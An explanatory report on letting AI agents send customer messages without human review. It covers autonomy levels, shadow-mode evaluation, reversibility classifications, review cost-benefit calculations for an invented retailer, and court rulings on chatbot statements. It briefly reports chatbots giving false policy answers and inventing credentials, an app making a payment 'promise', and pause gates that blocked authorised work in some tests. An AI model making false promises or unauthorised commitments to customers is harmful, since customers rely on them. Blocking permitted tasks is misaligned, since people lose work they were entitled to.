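# Letting AI agents send customer messages: autonomy levels and shadow-mode evaluation

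## What it means to let an agent send messages to customers

An AI agent for customer messages is a program built around a language model, which is software that produces text in response to text. It reads a customer's case, looks up the relevant records, writes a message and, if the company allows it, sends that message by email, chat or text. Companies use these agents to answer questions about orders, bills and returns, and to write notices that no customer asked for, such as a warning that a parcel will arrive late. In some companies, a member of staff reads every message before it goes out. In others, the agent sends certain messages without anyone reading them first. A company can vary the arrangement by type of message, for example by letting the agent answer parcel questions alone while a person handles every complaint.

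### How an agent produces a message

An agent chooses its own next step, whereas much automated customer service follows a path that a developer set in advance. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. The model reasons about the case, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it finishes the task, fails or needs an answer from the customer. Each tool is a function in the company's own software, such as one that looks up where a parcel is, and support agents often have between 5 and 15 of them. Nubank also gives its agents written procedures adapted from those its human staff follow. A procedure for a card that has not arrived might have the agent greet the customer, fetch the logistics data, ask questions that depend on the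 type of address and offer a new card if the problem remains.

Langfuse, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, traces one agent run in *Customer support chatbot*, a teaching example about an imaginary software company. A customer cannot add a colleague to a workspace and gets an error about a seat limit. The agent finds three resolved cases that look similar, retrieves two help articles and fetches the account record, which shows 10 of 10 seats in use. It then writes a reply that explains the limit and suggests either removing a former member or buying more seats. The run takes 3.1 seconds, and the writing step costs about one cent.

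The draft in that trace is stored text, and it reaches the customer only when other software passes it to the email or chat system. An agent has permission to send if it is technically able to deliver a message to a customer without a person approving that message. Instructing the agent to ask first doesn't remove this permission, because an agent with a working sending tool can still call it. To withhold permission reliably, the company leaves the tool unconnected or has its software route every draft to a queue where staff read it. Live chat needs particular care because chat software often passes the model's text straight to the customer with no separate sending step, so a company can grant permission to send without having decided to.

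### Drafting, acting and sending

An agent can be allowed to draft messages without being allowed to send them, and neither permission lets it change the customer's account. Drafting requires read access to the case and the records, which is already sensitive because the records may hold balances, transactions and home addresses. Sending delivers a message to the customer in the company's name. Acting means changing something, such as issuing a refund, correcting an address or cancelling an order. Nubank's agents have tools for reissuing a card or adjusting a payment plan. The trade publication ShortTermRentalz reported that the support assistant at Airbnb, the home-rental company, lets customers cancel a reservation or change its dates in the chat.

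For a customer who asks for a refund, the possible combinations look like this:

| May act on the account | May send | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The agent drafts a reply; a person issues the refund and sends the message |
| Yes | No | The agent issues the refund; a person reads and sends the confirmation |
| No | Yes | The agent replies on its own; a person issues the refund |
| Yes | Yes | The agent issues the refund and confirms it, with no person involved |

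The third row is less cautious than it looks, because an agent that cannot touch the account can still write that the money is on its way, and the customer will hold the company to that. The fourth row has a related problem, in which the agent confirms a refund that has failed. Gupta and colleagues explain that Nubank's rules address this by letting its agents confirm an outcome only when the tool has reported explicit success.

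Some published schemes grant the right to act and the right to send messages together. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, propose three patterns for small and medium-sized companies. A "read-first" agent searches, compares and drafts but cannot write to any system. A "prepare-and-approve" agent prepares emails, records or bookings for a person to confirm. A "standard-case" agent completes narrowly defined cases alone and passes every deviation to a person. The proposal is conceptual and has no field data behind it. A company can also divide the rights more finely than these patterns suggest, for example by letting an agent send delivery updates while a person confirms every refund. They also advise giving each agent its own identity in the company's systems, the narrowest permissions its job requires and credentials the company can revoke, which makes such a division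 practical. An agent that works through a shared staff account has all of that account's permissions.

### A retailer as the running example

The calculations throughout this report use an invented online retailer whose staff answer 20,000 customer messages a month. These messages fall into five message categories, each made up of messages with the same purpose and similar risk.

| Message category | Replies a month | Share |
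|---|---|---|
| Delivery status | 9,000 | 45% |
| Returns | 5,000 | 25% |
| Billing | 3,000 | 15% |
| Product advice | 2,000 | 10% |
| Complaints | 1,000 | 5% |

The retailer also occasionally sends the same notice to 40,000 customers, such as one about a warehouse delay or a change to its returns policy.

These volumes explain much of the appeal of automatic sending. If a person needs one minute to read and approve each draft, approving all 20,000 replies takes about 333 hours a month, roughly the working time of two full-time employees. Delivery status, the simplest category, accounts for 150 of those hours, and complaints account for about 17. In practice a complaint takes longer to check than a tracking update, but even at five minutes each, complaints would need only 83 hours, so automating delivery status would still save the most time.

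### Replies, proactive messages and the time left for a check

When an agent replies to a customer who wrote first, the customer has already set the recipient, the subject and roughly the timing, so the agent only has to get the text right. With a proactive message, which the company starts, the sender must also choose who receives it and when. A well-written delay notice does harm if it goes to customers whose parcels have already arrived.

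The two differ even more in scale. If 1% of the retailer's 20,000 monthly replies contain a mistake, 200 customers receive one, spread over weeks in which someone may notice the pattern. A mistake in the notice reaches 40,000 people at once. However, checking the notice takes little time per recipient. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on a single text for 40,000 customers spends 0.03 seconds on each, and no customer is waiting for an answer. If the agent personalises each copy with an order number or a new delivery date, reading the template is no longer enough, and someone has to check the data and the recipient list as well.

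The other limit on checking is the channel. A customer who sends an email usually expects to wait, so the retailer can have a person review the draft or impose a holding period, a delay after the agent decides to send during which a person or an automatic check can stop the message. A ten-minute hold would barely affect an email reply but would ruin live chat. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, told analysts that support has to answer "very, very quickly" and must never invent facts, according to CX Dive, a trade publication. Meeting the first demand makes the second harder, because the speed removes the time in which a person could catch an invented fact. A company can still show each chat draft to a member of staff, who uses, edits or ignores it, but staff must then be available whenever a customer is chatting.

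A company can hold a text message as long as it likes before sending it, as with email, but the customer tends to read it soon after it arrives, as with chat. A text message also has little room for the qualifications an email could include. Companies can undo the effects of some messages more fully than others, which affects how serious a mistake is.

Many AI agents don't need to respond within seconds. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 53 survey respondents who answered a question about a deployed agent's speed, 66% could tolerate response times of minutes or longer. Only 5 of the 20 teams needed real-time answers, including teams that run voice agents, and some of the others processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. The sample covers many kinds of agents, from insurance paperwork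 to software maintenance, so these shares do not carry over to customer messages. Still, they give a company reason to ask whether its customers need answers in seconds before it removes a human check to save time.

### From shadow mode to permission to send

In shadow mode, the agent drafts messages for real cases but nobody sends them, and staff handle the cases as before. The company can then compare the agent's drafts with what staff wrote, at no risk to customers from the drafts themselves. It can use hidden drafts, which staff do not see before they reply, or visible drafts, which may influence their wording.

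The next step is approval before sending, in which the agent drafts each message and a person must approve, edit or reject it. Customers now receive text that an agent wrote, so their protection depends on how carefully the person reads it.

An agent with permission to send delivers messages to customers without a person reading them first. A company grants this permission separately for each category of message and can withdraw it. Staff may still read a sample of messages afterwards, and the agent can still pass a case to a person, as Nubank's system does when the agent's confidence is low.

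Companies usually take the three in that order, with finer levels between them. Langfuse describes a close variant for an imaginary software company. The agent first drafts replies to old, resolved cases until the support team would want to use the drafts. Staff then edit and send its drafts on live cases. Once the difference between drafted and sent replies stays small across categories, and staff feedback is good, the agent answers customers directly. Langfuse also lets the agent answer directly in a category that has met the standard while staff keep handling the rest. This variant has no shadow run on live cases, so staff are already relying on the agent's drafts when it first deals with current customers, stock levels and policies.

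The practitioners Pan and colleagues interviewed were similarly cautious, and said they gave agents to their own employees first, where errors do less harm and people can catch them. Human approval is harder to sustain in live chat, because approving every message in real time can take as many staff as writing it. A company may therefore be tempted to go straight from shadow mode to automatic replies, which would leave the shadow run as its main evidence of how the agent performs.

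### How common autonomous sending is

The broadest official figures come from the United States and cover AI use in general. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses more detailed questions from the same survey. About 117,000 businesses responded, a rate of around 10%. Writing or editing was the most common task for generative AI, at 85%. But 66% of the firms that used AI used it only to assist people with their tasks.

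If 18% of US firms use AI and about a third of those use it for more than assistance, a rough upper limit of 6% could have an agent that writes to customers unsupervised. Some of that 6% will be automating something else, but the true share could also exceed the limit, since a firm may well describe an agent that answers customers as a help to its staff. The estimate also counts firms rather than messages, and large firms adopt AI more often and presumably write to more customers. The working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), reports AI use at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment.

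British data is older and comes from a 2024 Bank of England survey. The Stack reported that one in 50 uses of AI in financial services in that survey involved fully autonomous decisions, a category that covers far more than messages. The 2026 edition includes questions about AI agents, and Whittaker (2026), a lawyer at Burges Salmon, expected its results by the end of the year.

Some companies go much further than these averages. Gupta and colleagues report that Nubank has five agents in production that talk directly with customers about card delivery, debt, credit limits, card management and product questions. Airbnb (2026) wrote in its first-quarter results that over 40% of issues from guests who used its AI assistant ended without a human agent, up from roughly a third in the last quarter of 2025. Fortune (2026) gave 45% for the tool after the second quarter. For the third quarter, The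 Straits Times' *Airbnb lifts annual revenue growth forecast on resilient global travel demand* (2026) reported about 40% of all support issues, whether or not they went through the assistant, up from one-third in the second quarter.

None of Airbnb's percentages is a share of messages. One resolved issue may involve a dozen messages, and the agent may send several alone before a person takes over an issue. Company-wide figures also hide differences between categories. Coverage is the share of messages in a category that the agent sends without a person. If the invented retailer's agent sent 7,200 of the 9,000 delivery replies and nothing else, its coverage would be 80% for delivery status and zero for complaints, but the company could truthfully report 36% overall.

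In the survey by Pan and colleagues, external customers were the main users of 40% of deployed agents, but the interviews suggested that even these agents typically supported human experts who checked the output. The data dates from April to November 2025, and the researchers caution against reading it as an estimate of prevalence.

Vendors' surveys give much higher numbers for adoption. In Salesforce's *State of Service* (2026), 66% of service organisations reported using agentic AI, up from 39% in spring 2025, though an organisation whose staff approve every draft could answer yes. Sinch, which sells messaging services and so has an interest in the subject, commissioned a poll of more than 2,500 industry leaders. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reported that nearly two-thirds of them had agents running, while 74% had shut down or rolled back an agent for customer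 communications after governance failures. The second share is larger than the first, so either some respondents were describing agents they no longer ran, or the two questions had different bases. Even if the poll's figures are too high, many companies seem to have let agents communicate with customers and later withdrawn that permission, most often over worries about exposing customers' data.

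## Working out what a wrong message costs

If an agent overwrites a delivery address by mistake, staff can usually restore the old one from a log, but they can't take back an email that gave a customer the wrong delivery date. The company can send a correction, and the harm depends largely on how much that correction repairs. Before a company decides which messages an agent may send alone, it therefore has to ask whether it could undo a wrong one and, if not, estimate the loss.

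Most actions that AI agents take for companies can be undone, but a support agent with permission to send messages takes an irreversible one in almost every case it handles. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a large sample of the tool calls that agents made through the public interface to Claude, the company's family of language models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, and the paper's example is sending an email to a customer. Claude assigned these labels, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and programmers can normally restore an earlier version of their code.

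### Two ways to classify a sent message

Researchers disagree about whether a correction undoes a message. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study what happens when a user changes the instructions while an agent is working on a task. They call an action idempotent if it changes nothing outside the agent, such as reading a file, and reversible if another action undoes it exactly, as deleting a file undoes creating it. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further step can make the result acceptable under the new instructions. Their examples are a sent email, which the agent can follow with a correction, and a booked ticket, which it can cancel for a fee. An action is irreversible if no such step exists or its cost is prohibitive, as with a settled payment.

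The scheme borrows from database theory, where designers of long transactions plan a compensating step for each stage that might fail. Zhai and colleagues show that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with its new instructions, some cost is unavoidable, however well the agent plans. The proof follows directly from the definitions, but it means that a better model won't lower the cost of a message it has already sent. To do that, the company has to change the tools or arrange the work so that irreversible steps come late.

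Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Nearest class in Zhai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Act alone | Idempotent |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen the change | Act, then notify | Reversible |
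| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Compensable |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Compensable or irreversible, depending on cost |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible, as after a disclosure | Never act alone | Irreversible |

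In this scheme, deliberately delivering content to an outsider is always R4, even if someone can later delete the stored message, because the outsider may already have read it. A company may lower the class of some other actions if it documents the reason, but it may not lower the class of a disclosure.

The two schemes differ over whose situation a correction has to put right. For Zhai and colleagues, a correction succeeds if the result suits the person instructing the agent. Waghmare and Sufi also consider the outside recipient, who may have acted on the message. Other work from 2026 divides in the same way. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation message can follow it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes sending an email as irreversible because the software cannot restore the earlier state by itself. The *Model AI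 Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, uses emails to external parties as its example of an action that is hard to reverse, unlike meetings, which an agent can easily reschedule.

### Three mistakes under both schemes

Suppose the retailer's agent tells a customer that a parcel will arrive on Thursday, but it will actually arrive on Friday. The message is compensable under Zhai and colleagues' definition, and correcting it on Wednesday costs almost nothing. By Thursday evening, the customer has stayed at home all day, and the retailer can only apologise or offer a voucher. A single label for "sent email" doesn't capture how much less a correction helps a day later. Under Waghmare and Sufi's classification, the message is R4 as soon as it arrives.

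Suppose the agent promises an $80 refund that the customer is not entitled to. The retailer can send a correction, but the customer may have already spent the money, and a court may hold the retailer to the promise. The retailer can also compensate the customer by paying the $80. That cost is bounded and knowable, so the money alone would fit R2. The message is still R4 because an action takes the highest class of any of its effects.

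If the agent includes another customer's address and order history in a message, the leak is irreversible under both definitions, because no later message can make the recipient forget the address. This is true even though Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable.

The class that Zhai and colleagues would assign therefore depends on what is wrong with the message, but the company has to grant or refuse permission before it knows that. It can judge a category of messages only by the mistakes that could occur in it, which favours the stricter scheme. But if every message to a customer is R4, the retailer can't use the class to distinguish a tracking update from a reply to a complaint. The suggested policy would also rule out automatic sending unless the company explicitly authorised it. Waghmare and Sufi themselves treat reversibility as separate from severity. A retailer would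 do better to assume that a correction will repair only part of the damage, and to estimate how much will remain.

There is little evidence for the stricter scheme on this point. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 software tools that agents can use and placed 115 in R4. One of the two authors then reviewed a sample of 150 and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the original class, 67 were higher and six were lower. The reviewer made 139 of the ratings by approving an AI system's proposals in batches. No independent person rated the tools, so the 51% match doesn't measure accuracy or prove that the classes are unsound.

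The reviewer kept 30 of the 34 tools in R4 but only 5 of the 16 rated tools in R2, and moved the other 11 higher. This suggests that "compensable" is hard to apply consistently, although the numbers are small. The paper's recovery experiments involved files, databases and unsaved text in web browsers, and none measured what people do after receiving a wrong message. Zhai and colleagues also have no data on whether corrections work, because they tested their ideas on simulated tools that they had labelled in advance.

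### When a review is worth its cost

A company can estimate the remaining damage in money and compare it with the cost of having someone review the draft. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for this comparison. The rule is intended for software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the derivation also applies to messages. Let p be the share of drafts that contain an error, L the average loss when an error reaches a customer, d the share of errors that reviewers catch, and c the cost of one review.

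Sending a draft without review leads to an average loss of p × L. Reviewing it costs c, and the errors that reviewers miss still lead to a loss of p × (1 − d) × L. Review is the cheaper choice when

p × d × L > c

The left side is the loss that an average review prevents. Reviewers sometimes introduce mistakes, so d should be the share they catch minus the share they add. The rule is theoretical, and the paper does not test it on real reviewers.

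For the retailer, we assume that a review costs $1, which covers about a minute of staff time including overheads, and that reviewers catch 70% of errors.

| | Delivery status | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Replies a month | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate (p) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Loss per error (L) | $50 | $400 |
| Loss prevented per review (p × d × L) | $0.18 | $5.60 |
| Monthly cost of reviewing every reply | $9,000 | $1,000 |
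| Monthly loss prevented | $1,575 | $5,600 |

Reviewing delivery replies would cost the retailer $9,000 a month and prevent $1,575 of losses, so on these figures it should let the agent send them without review. It should keep reviewing replies to complaints, where the benefit is $4.60 per reply. But if each of those takes five minutes to check, the review costs $5 and the benefit falls to 60 cents.

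The loss per error is the hardest number to estimate. The $50 for a delivery mistake might be $10 for handling another contact, a $15 voucher and a 5% chance of losing a customer worth $500. The $400 for a complaint might be $150 in promises the retailer has to honour, $50 of a senior employee's time and a 40% chance of losing the same customer. The chance of losing the customer makes up half of each total, and the retailer is least likely to have data on it because customers who leave often don't give a reason. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* advises assigning monetary values to errors only where evidence supports the amounts, and otherwise ranking errors by severity.

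The retailer does not need precise figures. At $1 per review and a 70% catch rate, a review saves more than it costs once the error rate times the loss per error (p × L) exceeds $1.43. Delivery replies would reach that point at an error rate of about 2.9%, nearly six times the assumed rate, and complaints would fall below it at about 0.36%. An estimate of the loss that is wrong by a factor of two would therefore not change whether to review either type of message.

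The catch rate also depends on how much time the reviewer spends. In an experiment described in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), AI agents reviewing another AI's drafts caught 32% of the defective ones when they could look up one fact, 48% with three lookups and all of them with nine. The experimenters counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check of nine lookups, or 27 minutes, was worth doing only if more than 4.5% of drafts were defective.

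A short check can save time even when a full check would not. At a 2% error rate, an unchecked draft in that experiment has an expected loss of 12 minutes. One lookup takes 3 minutes and prevents 3.8 minutes of that loss, whereas a full check takes 27 minutes and prevents all 12. Human reviewers may behave differently, but only one fact in a delivery reply usually matters, the date. If a reviewer could compare it with the tracking record in ten seconds, at a cost of about 17 cents, and still catch 70% of errors, reviewing delivery replies would roughly break even.

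Companies should measure d instead of asking reviewers to estimate it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects, because they ran generic checks.

Reviewers with too much to read also catch fewer errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) explains that when messages need more reviewing time than staff have, either some go unread or each gets less attention, and more errors slip through as volume grows. It cites patent offices, where examiners searched less and granted patents of lower average validity after promotions that gave them fewer hours per application. If the retailer had 200 reviewing hours a month for all 20,000 replies, its staff could spend 36 seconds on each. If they stopped reading delivery replies, they would have 65 seconds for each of the rest. Reviewing delivery replies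 therefore leaves staff less time for complaints, where they then miss more errors.

### One mistake in thousands of messages

The rule works for independent errors, such as a typo in one customer's message. But an agent can also repeat the same mistake in every conversation where the subject comes up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes two ways this happens. A system may retain wrong information and reuse it, or one error may affect several later steps.

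Suppose the retailer shortens its returns window from 60 days to 30 but forgets to update one help article. The agent reads the old article and tells customers they have 60 days, in 3,000 replies a month. Nobody complains until a customer tries to return something on day 31, and by then about 3,000 people have the promise in writing. If a quarter of them rely on it and each late return costs the retailer $80, the total loss is $60,000, or $20 per wrong message.

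If this happens once in two years, 2.5% of all returns replies in that period are wrong for this reason. The rule undervalues reviewing returns replies because it counts only the error prevented in the message under review. It gives 0.025 × 0.7 × $20, or $0.35 per review, which is below the $1 cost and would suggest not reviewing these replies at all. But a reviewer who notices the wrong window on the first day can have the article corrected, and the agent then stops making the mistake.

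The retailer can get most of that benefit by reading only a few replies. If staff read ten returns replies a day, about six will mention the window, and at the assumed catch rate, the chance of missing the mistake in all six is less than 0.1%. These checks cost about $300 a month, or $7,200 over the two years, and avoid most of a $60,000 loss. However, misses can share a cause too, since a reviewer who learned the policy from the same outdated article will approve all six.

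Staff can also repeat an error from an outdated article, but they are less likely than agents to all give the same wrong answer for a month, because they talk to each other and remember meetings about new policies. IMDA adds that agents' speed makes it harder for people to stop a mistake before it does harm.

### One notice to 40,000 people

The retailer's occasional notices also concentrate risk in a single moment. The rule still works if the retailer applies it to the whole text rather than to each copy. Suppose a wrong notice costs only $1 per recipient, mostly in extra questions to support, and 0.5% of notices contain an error. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on a notice, at a cost of $20, prevents an average loss of 0.005 × 0.7 × $40,000, or $140.

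A second reviewer is also worth paying for. After the first review, the chance of a remaining error is 0.15%, so a second person who catches 70% of the remaining errors prevents a further $42 in expected losses. A third would prevent about $13 and cost $20. These figures overstate the benefit of the second and third reviewers, since people who read the same text tend to overlook the same things.

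The loss can also grow faster than the number of recipients. If 5% of them write back, the retailer receives 2,000 extra messages at once, about as many as it normally handles in three days, so its other customers wait longer. The correction also has to go to all 40,000 people, and some will read only one of the two notices.

### Rare losses that an average hides

An average can also mislead when it misses rare, expensive errors. Suppose one in every thousand errors in delivery replies reveals another customer's address and costs the retailer $100,000 in legal work, compensation and lost business. With 45 errors a month, this would happen about once every 22 months and raise the average loss per error from $50 to about $150. A retailer that used six months of records would have roughly a three in four chance of seeing no such case, and would then estimate the average at $50.

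Using the correct average raises the loss prevented per review to $0.52, which is below $1, so under the rule, the retailer would still send delivery replies without review and accept an occasional leak. The retailer may be able to afford that, but the customer whose address was leaked did not agree to that risk, and much of their loss never appears in the retailer's accounts.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that in a weighted quality score, good performance on ordinary measures can always offset some failure on a critical one, whatever the weights. Suppose protecting customers' data counts for 10% of an agent's score. An agent that scores zero on data protection and 100% on everything else gets 90% overall, and so ranks above an agent that scores 85% on every measure.

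To address this, a company can set separate limits for severe errors, which are faults it considers unacceptable at almost any rate, such as making a false promise, disclosing another customer's data or making a wrong legal statement. It defines these errors in advance and sets a maximum rate for each. An agent that exceeds any of these rates does not qualify for automatic sending, whatever its average. The company then compares p × d × L with c only for categories in which the agent stays within the limits.

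### Waiting until more is known

A company can also delay a message until it has better information. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. They argued that if an action is irreversible and its consequences will become clearer later, acting now gives up the chance to use that knowledge, and that this loss counts against acting now even for someone who is neutral about risk. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open "option value".

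The same logic applies to a parcel whose tracking record is out of date. Suppose an immediate answer is worth $8 to the retailer because it avoids further contact, but there is a 10% chance that the delivery date it gives is wrong, which would cost $50. Sending now is worth $8 − $5, or $3. In two hours the parcel will pass another scanner and the date will be certain. The answer will then be worth only $6, since some customers will have written again, but waiting is still better by $3. If the retailer could withdraw a wrong date at no cost, it would be better to send at once.

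Waiting is worthwhile in this example only if the chance of error is above 4% and new information is coming. An ordinary delivery reply has an error rate of 0.5%, so the retailer should send it immediately. The retailer should also apologize for a broken vase immediately, because waiting two hours wouldn't make the apology more accurate.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that agents pause for specific reasons instead of general uncertainty. An agent should stop if it lacks information that the next action requires, if it cannot confirm a fact on which the action depends, or if the action would create a commitment that nobody has authorised. These conditions match the three mistakes above fairly well. An agent may reveal someone else's data because it does not know which of two customers with the same name is writing, give a wrong date because it did not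 check the latest scan, or promise a refund without authorisation. It should ask for the missing detail in the first case, make one limited check in the second and request approval in the third. If that fails, it should hand the case over.

In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, software that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions. It also stopped agents from proceeding in 8% to 25% of the scenarios where they had authorisation.

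Delay has victims of its own. A customer who learns about a late parcel after waiting at home has gained nothing from the retailer's caution. The retailer can include this in the rule by adding the cost of delay, w, to the cost of the review:

p × d × L > c + w

If delivery replies wait two hours for a reviewer, and 5% of customers write again at a cost of $5 each, the cost of delay, w, is $0.25 per reply. A review prevents only $0.18 in losses, so the retailer would lose money even if reviewers' time were free. For complaints, review would lose money only if delay cost more than $4.60 per reply.

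Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *POLAR* that blocking an agent's changes can make it complete fewer tasks. They tested a gate that refuses a change unless it can find an adequate way to undo it. Average task scores fell for five of six models in simulated retail service, in one case from 0.455 to 0.213, but rose for four of the six in simulated airline service. The scores measure completed tasks and do not count the harm that refusals prevented. The gate also refused changes outright instead of asking a person to review them, so human review would probably lower scores less.

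Staff make mistakes too. If the retailer's staff gave a wrong date in 1% of delivery replies, 90 customers a month would get a wrong date, compared with 45 from the agent. A company that keeps people in charge because the agent makes errors needs to know how many errors its people make, but few companies score their staff's messages carefully enough to find out.

The case for waiting is stronger when the company is deciding whether to grant permission at all, because withdrawing permission later won't undo the messages the agent has already sent. Running the agent in shadow mode first lets the company learn the error rate. The company gives up some savings during the delay, with very little harm to customers. Once the error rate is clear enough to decide, waiting longer has no option value.

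## How a company answers for what its agent writes

The invented retailer's $400 estimate for a wrong reply to a complaint included the cost of honouring any promises in the reply and the chance of losing the customer. Both depend on how other people treat a message that software wrote. A court may hold the company responsible for it, a customer may post it online, and people may trust the company less for years. Managers tend to call all of these "brand risk", but the evidence is much better for some than for others. A company can also lose a case that hardly anyone hears about, or embarrass itself without breaking any law.

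### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerns a refund of a few hundred dollars. It came from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the lower fare by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's bereavement page, where Air Canada ruled out claims after travel.

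Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, flew, and applied for the refund well within the 90 days, but the airline refused. When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat in February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link to the correct page.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot is part of Air Canada's website and that the company is responsible for everything on the site.

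The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires five things: the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement carelessly, the customer reasonably relied on the statement, and that reliance caused a loss. Rivers found all five. Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust its bereavement page more than its chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other.

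He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, so the airline paid roughly what its chatbot had promised.

The decision has limited authority. As Business Law Today points out, it did not come from a court. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on. The case therefore doesn't settle whether such terms could protect a company, or whether a record of careful testing would count as reasonable care. A company that has tested its agent and kept the results could at least offer them as evidence.

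Moffatt had also phoned the airline and asked an employee about the fare. Nobody could show whether the employee had mentioned claims after travel, but the screenshot showed the chatbot's answer. A customer who receives a wrong message in writing already has evidence for a claim against the company.

### Rulings in 2026

Two German courts have since taken a similar view. Aesthetify, which sells cosmetic treatments, used a chatbot on its website to book appointments and answer questions. When asked about the company's two managing directors, who are doctors, the chatbot gave them specialist titles they did not hold (Eckert, *Liability for AI*, 2026). In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop. The law firm Härting explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The court also rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third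 party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The judgment was not yet final in June, because the court had allowed an appeal.

The court awarded the claimant, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, only €260 plus interest. The order matters more, because the managing directors face detention if the company disobeys it. German law does not require fault for an order of this kind, so proof of careful testing would not have helped Aesthetify. Complying is also harder with a chatbot than with a web page, which a company can correct once, because a language model may make the same false claim again in different words.

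Later that month, Google argued before a regional court in Munich that people could check its AI-written search summaries by following the links to the sources. The court rejected this argument, as Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) reports. The judgment, LG München I (2026), classifies the summaries as Google's own content. The case concerned false accusations against publishers rather than messages to customers, but Air Canada had made much the same argument about its link. A company should not expect a link to the correct policy to excuse a wrong answer.

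A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* describes a user who asked a general AI app about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. The app then "promised" to pay ¥100,000 if its answer was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise did not express the operator's intention and did not bind the operator. In the court's view, an operator must warn users prominently about errors and take reasonable technical measures, but need not guarantee accuracy.

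That case probably helps a retailer little. The app's operator had no connection with the university, but a retailer's agent that promises an $80 refund is writing about the retailer's own money and terms, so customers have good reason to rely on what it writes.

Canadian and German courts held companies responsible for what their software wrote, but in the Hangzhou case the operator was not bound by its app's promise. Having taken care can be a defence in British Columbia and Hangzhou, but not against a German order to stop. Companies also answer for what their employees write, so an agent's wrong message is no worse in law than the same message from an employee, but the company's exposure grows because an agent can repeat the message thousands of times.

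PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms, flagged false AI output as a compliance concern in its 2026 oversight report and told firms to prepare procedures for agents that may exceed what the user intended. Since May 2025, companies have also been able to buy insurance through Lloyd's of London against court claims by people harmed by a poorly performing AI product. This insurance doesn't cover the business a company loses when customers leave without suing.

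### Telling customers that an AI wrote to them

In the European Union, a company that lets an agent send messages must also make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required this disclosure from AI systems that interact directly with people since 2 August 2026. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the Act but not this one, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The only grace period in Article 50 is for machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. Systems on the market before August have until 2 December to add them, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

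The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A retailer that builds its own agent is the provider. A retailer that buys a finished product can usually expect the vendor to build in the notice, but should check, especially if the agent carries the retailer's brand. The rule also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU receive the output.

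The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) give the example of an AI label at the top of an agent's email. Neither a clause in the terms and conditions nor a vague word such as "assistant" is enough. The agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. Providers can skip the AI notice when it is obvious that the sender is an AI, but the Commission does not accept this exception for help-desk chatbots. The guidelines are not binding, but emailexpert expects national authorities to follow them (*Brussels publishes AI Act transparency guidelines*, 2026).

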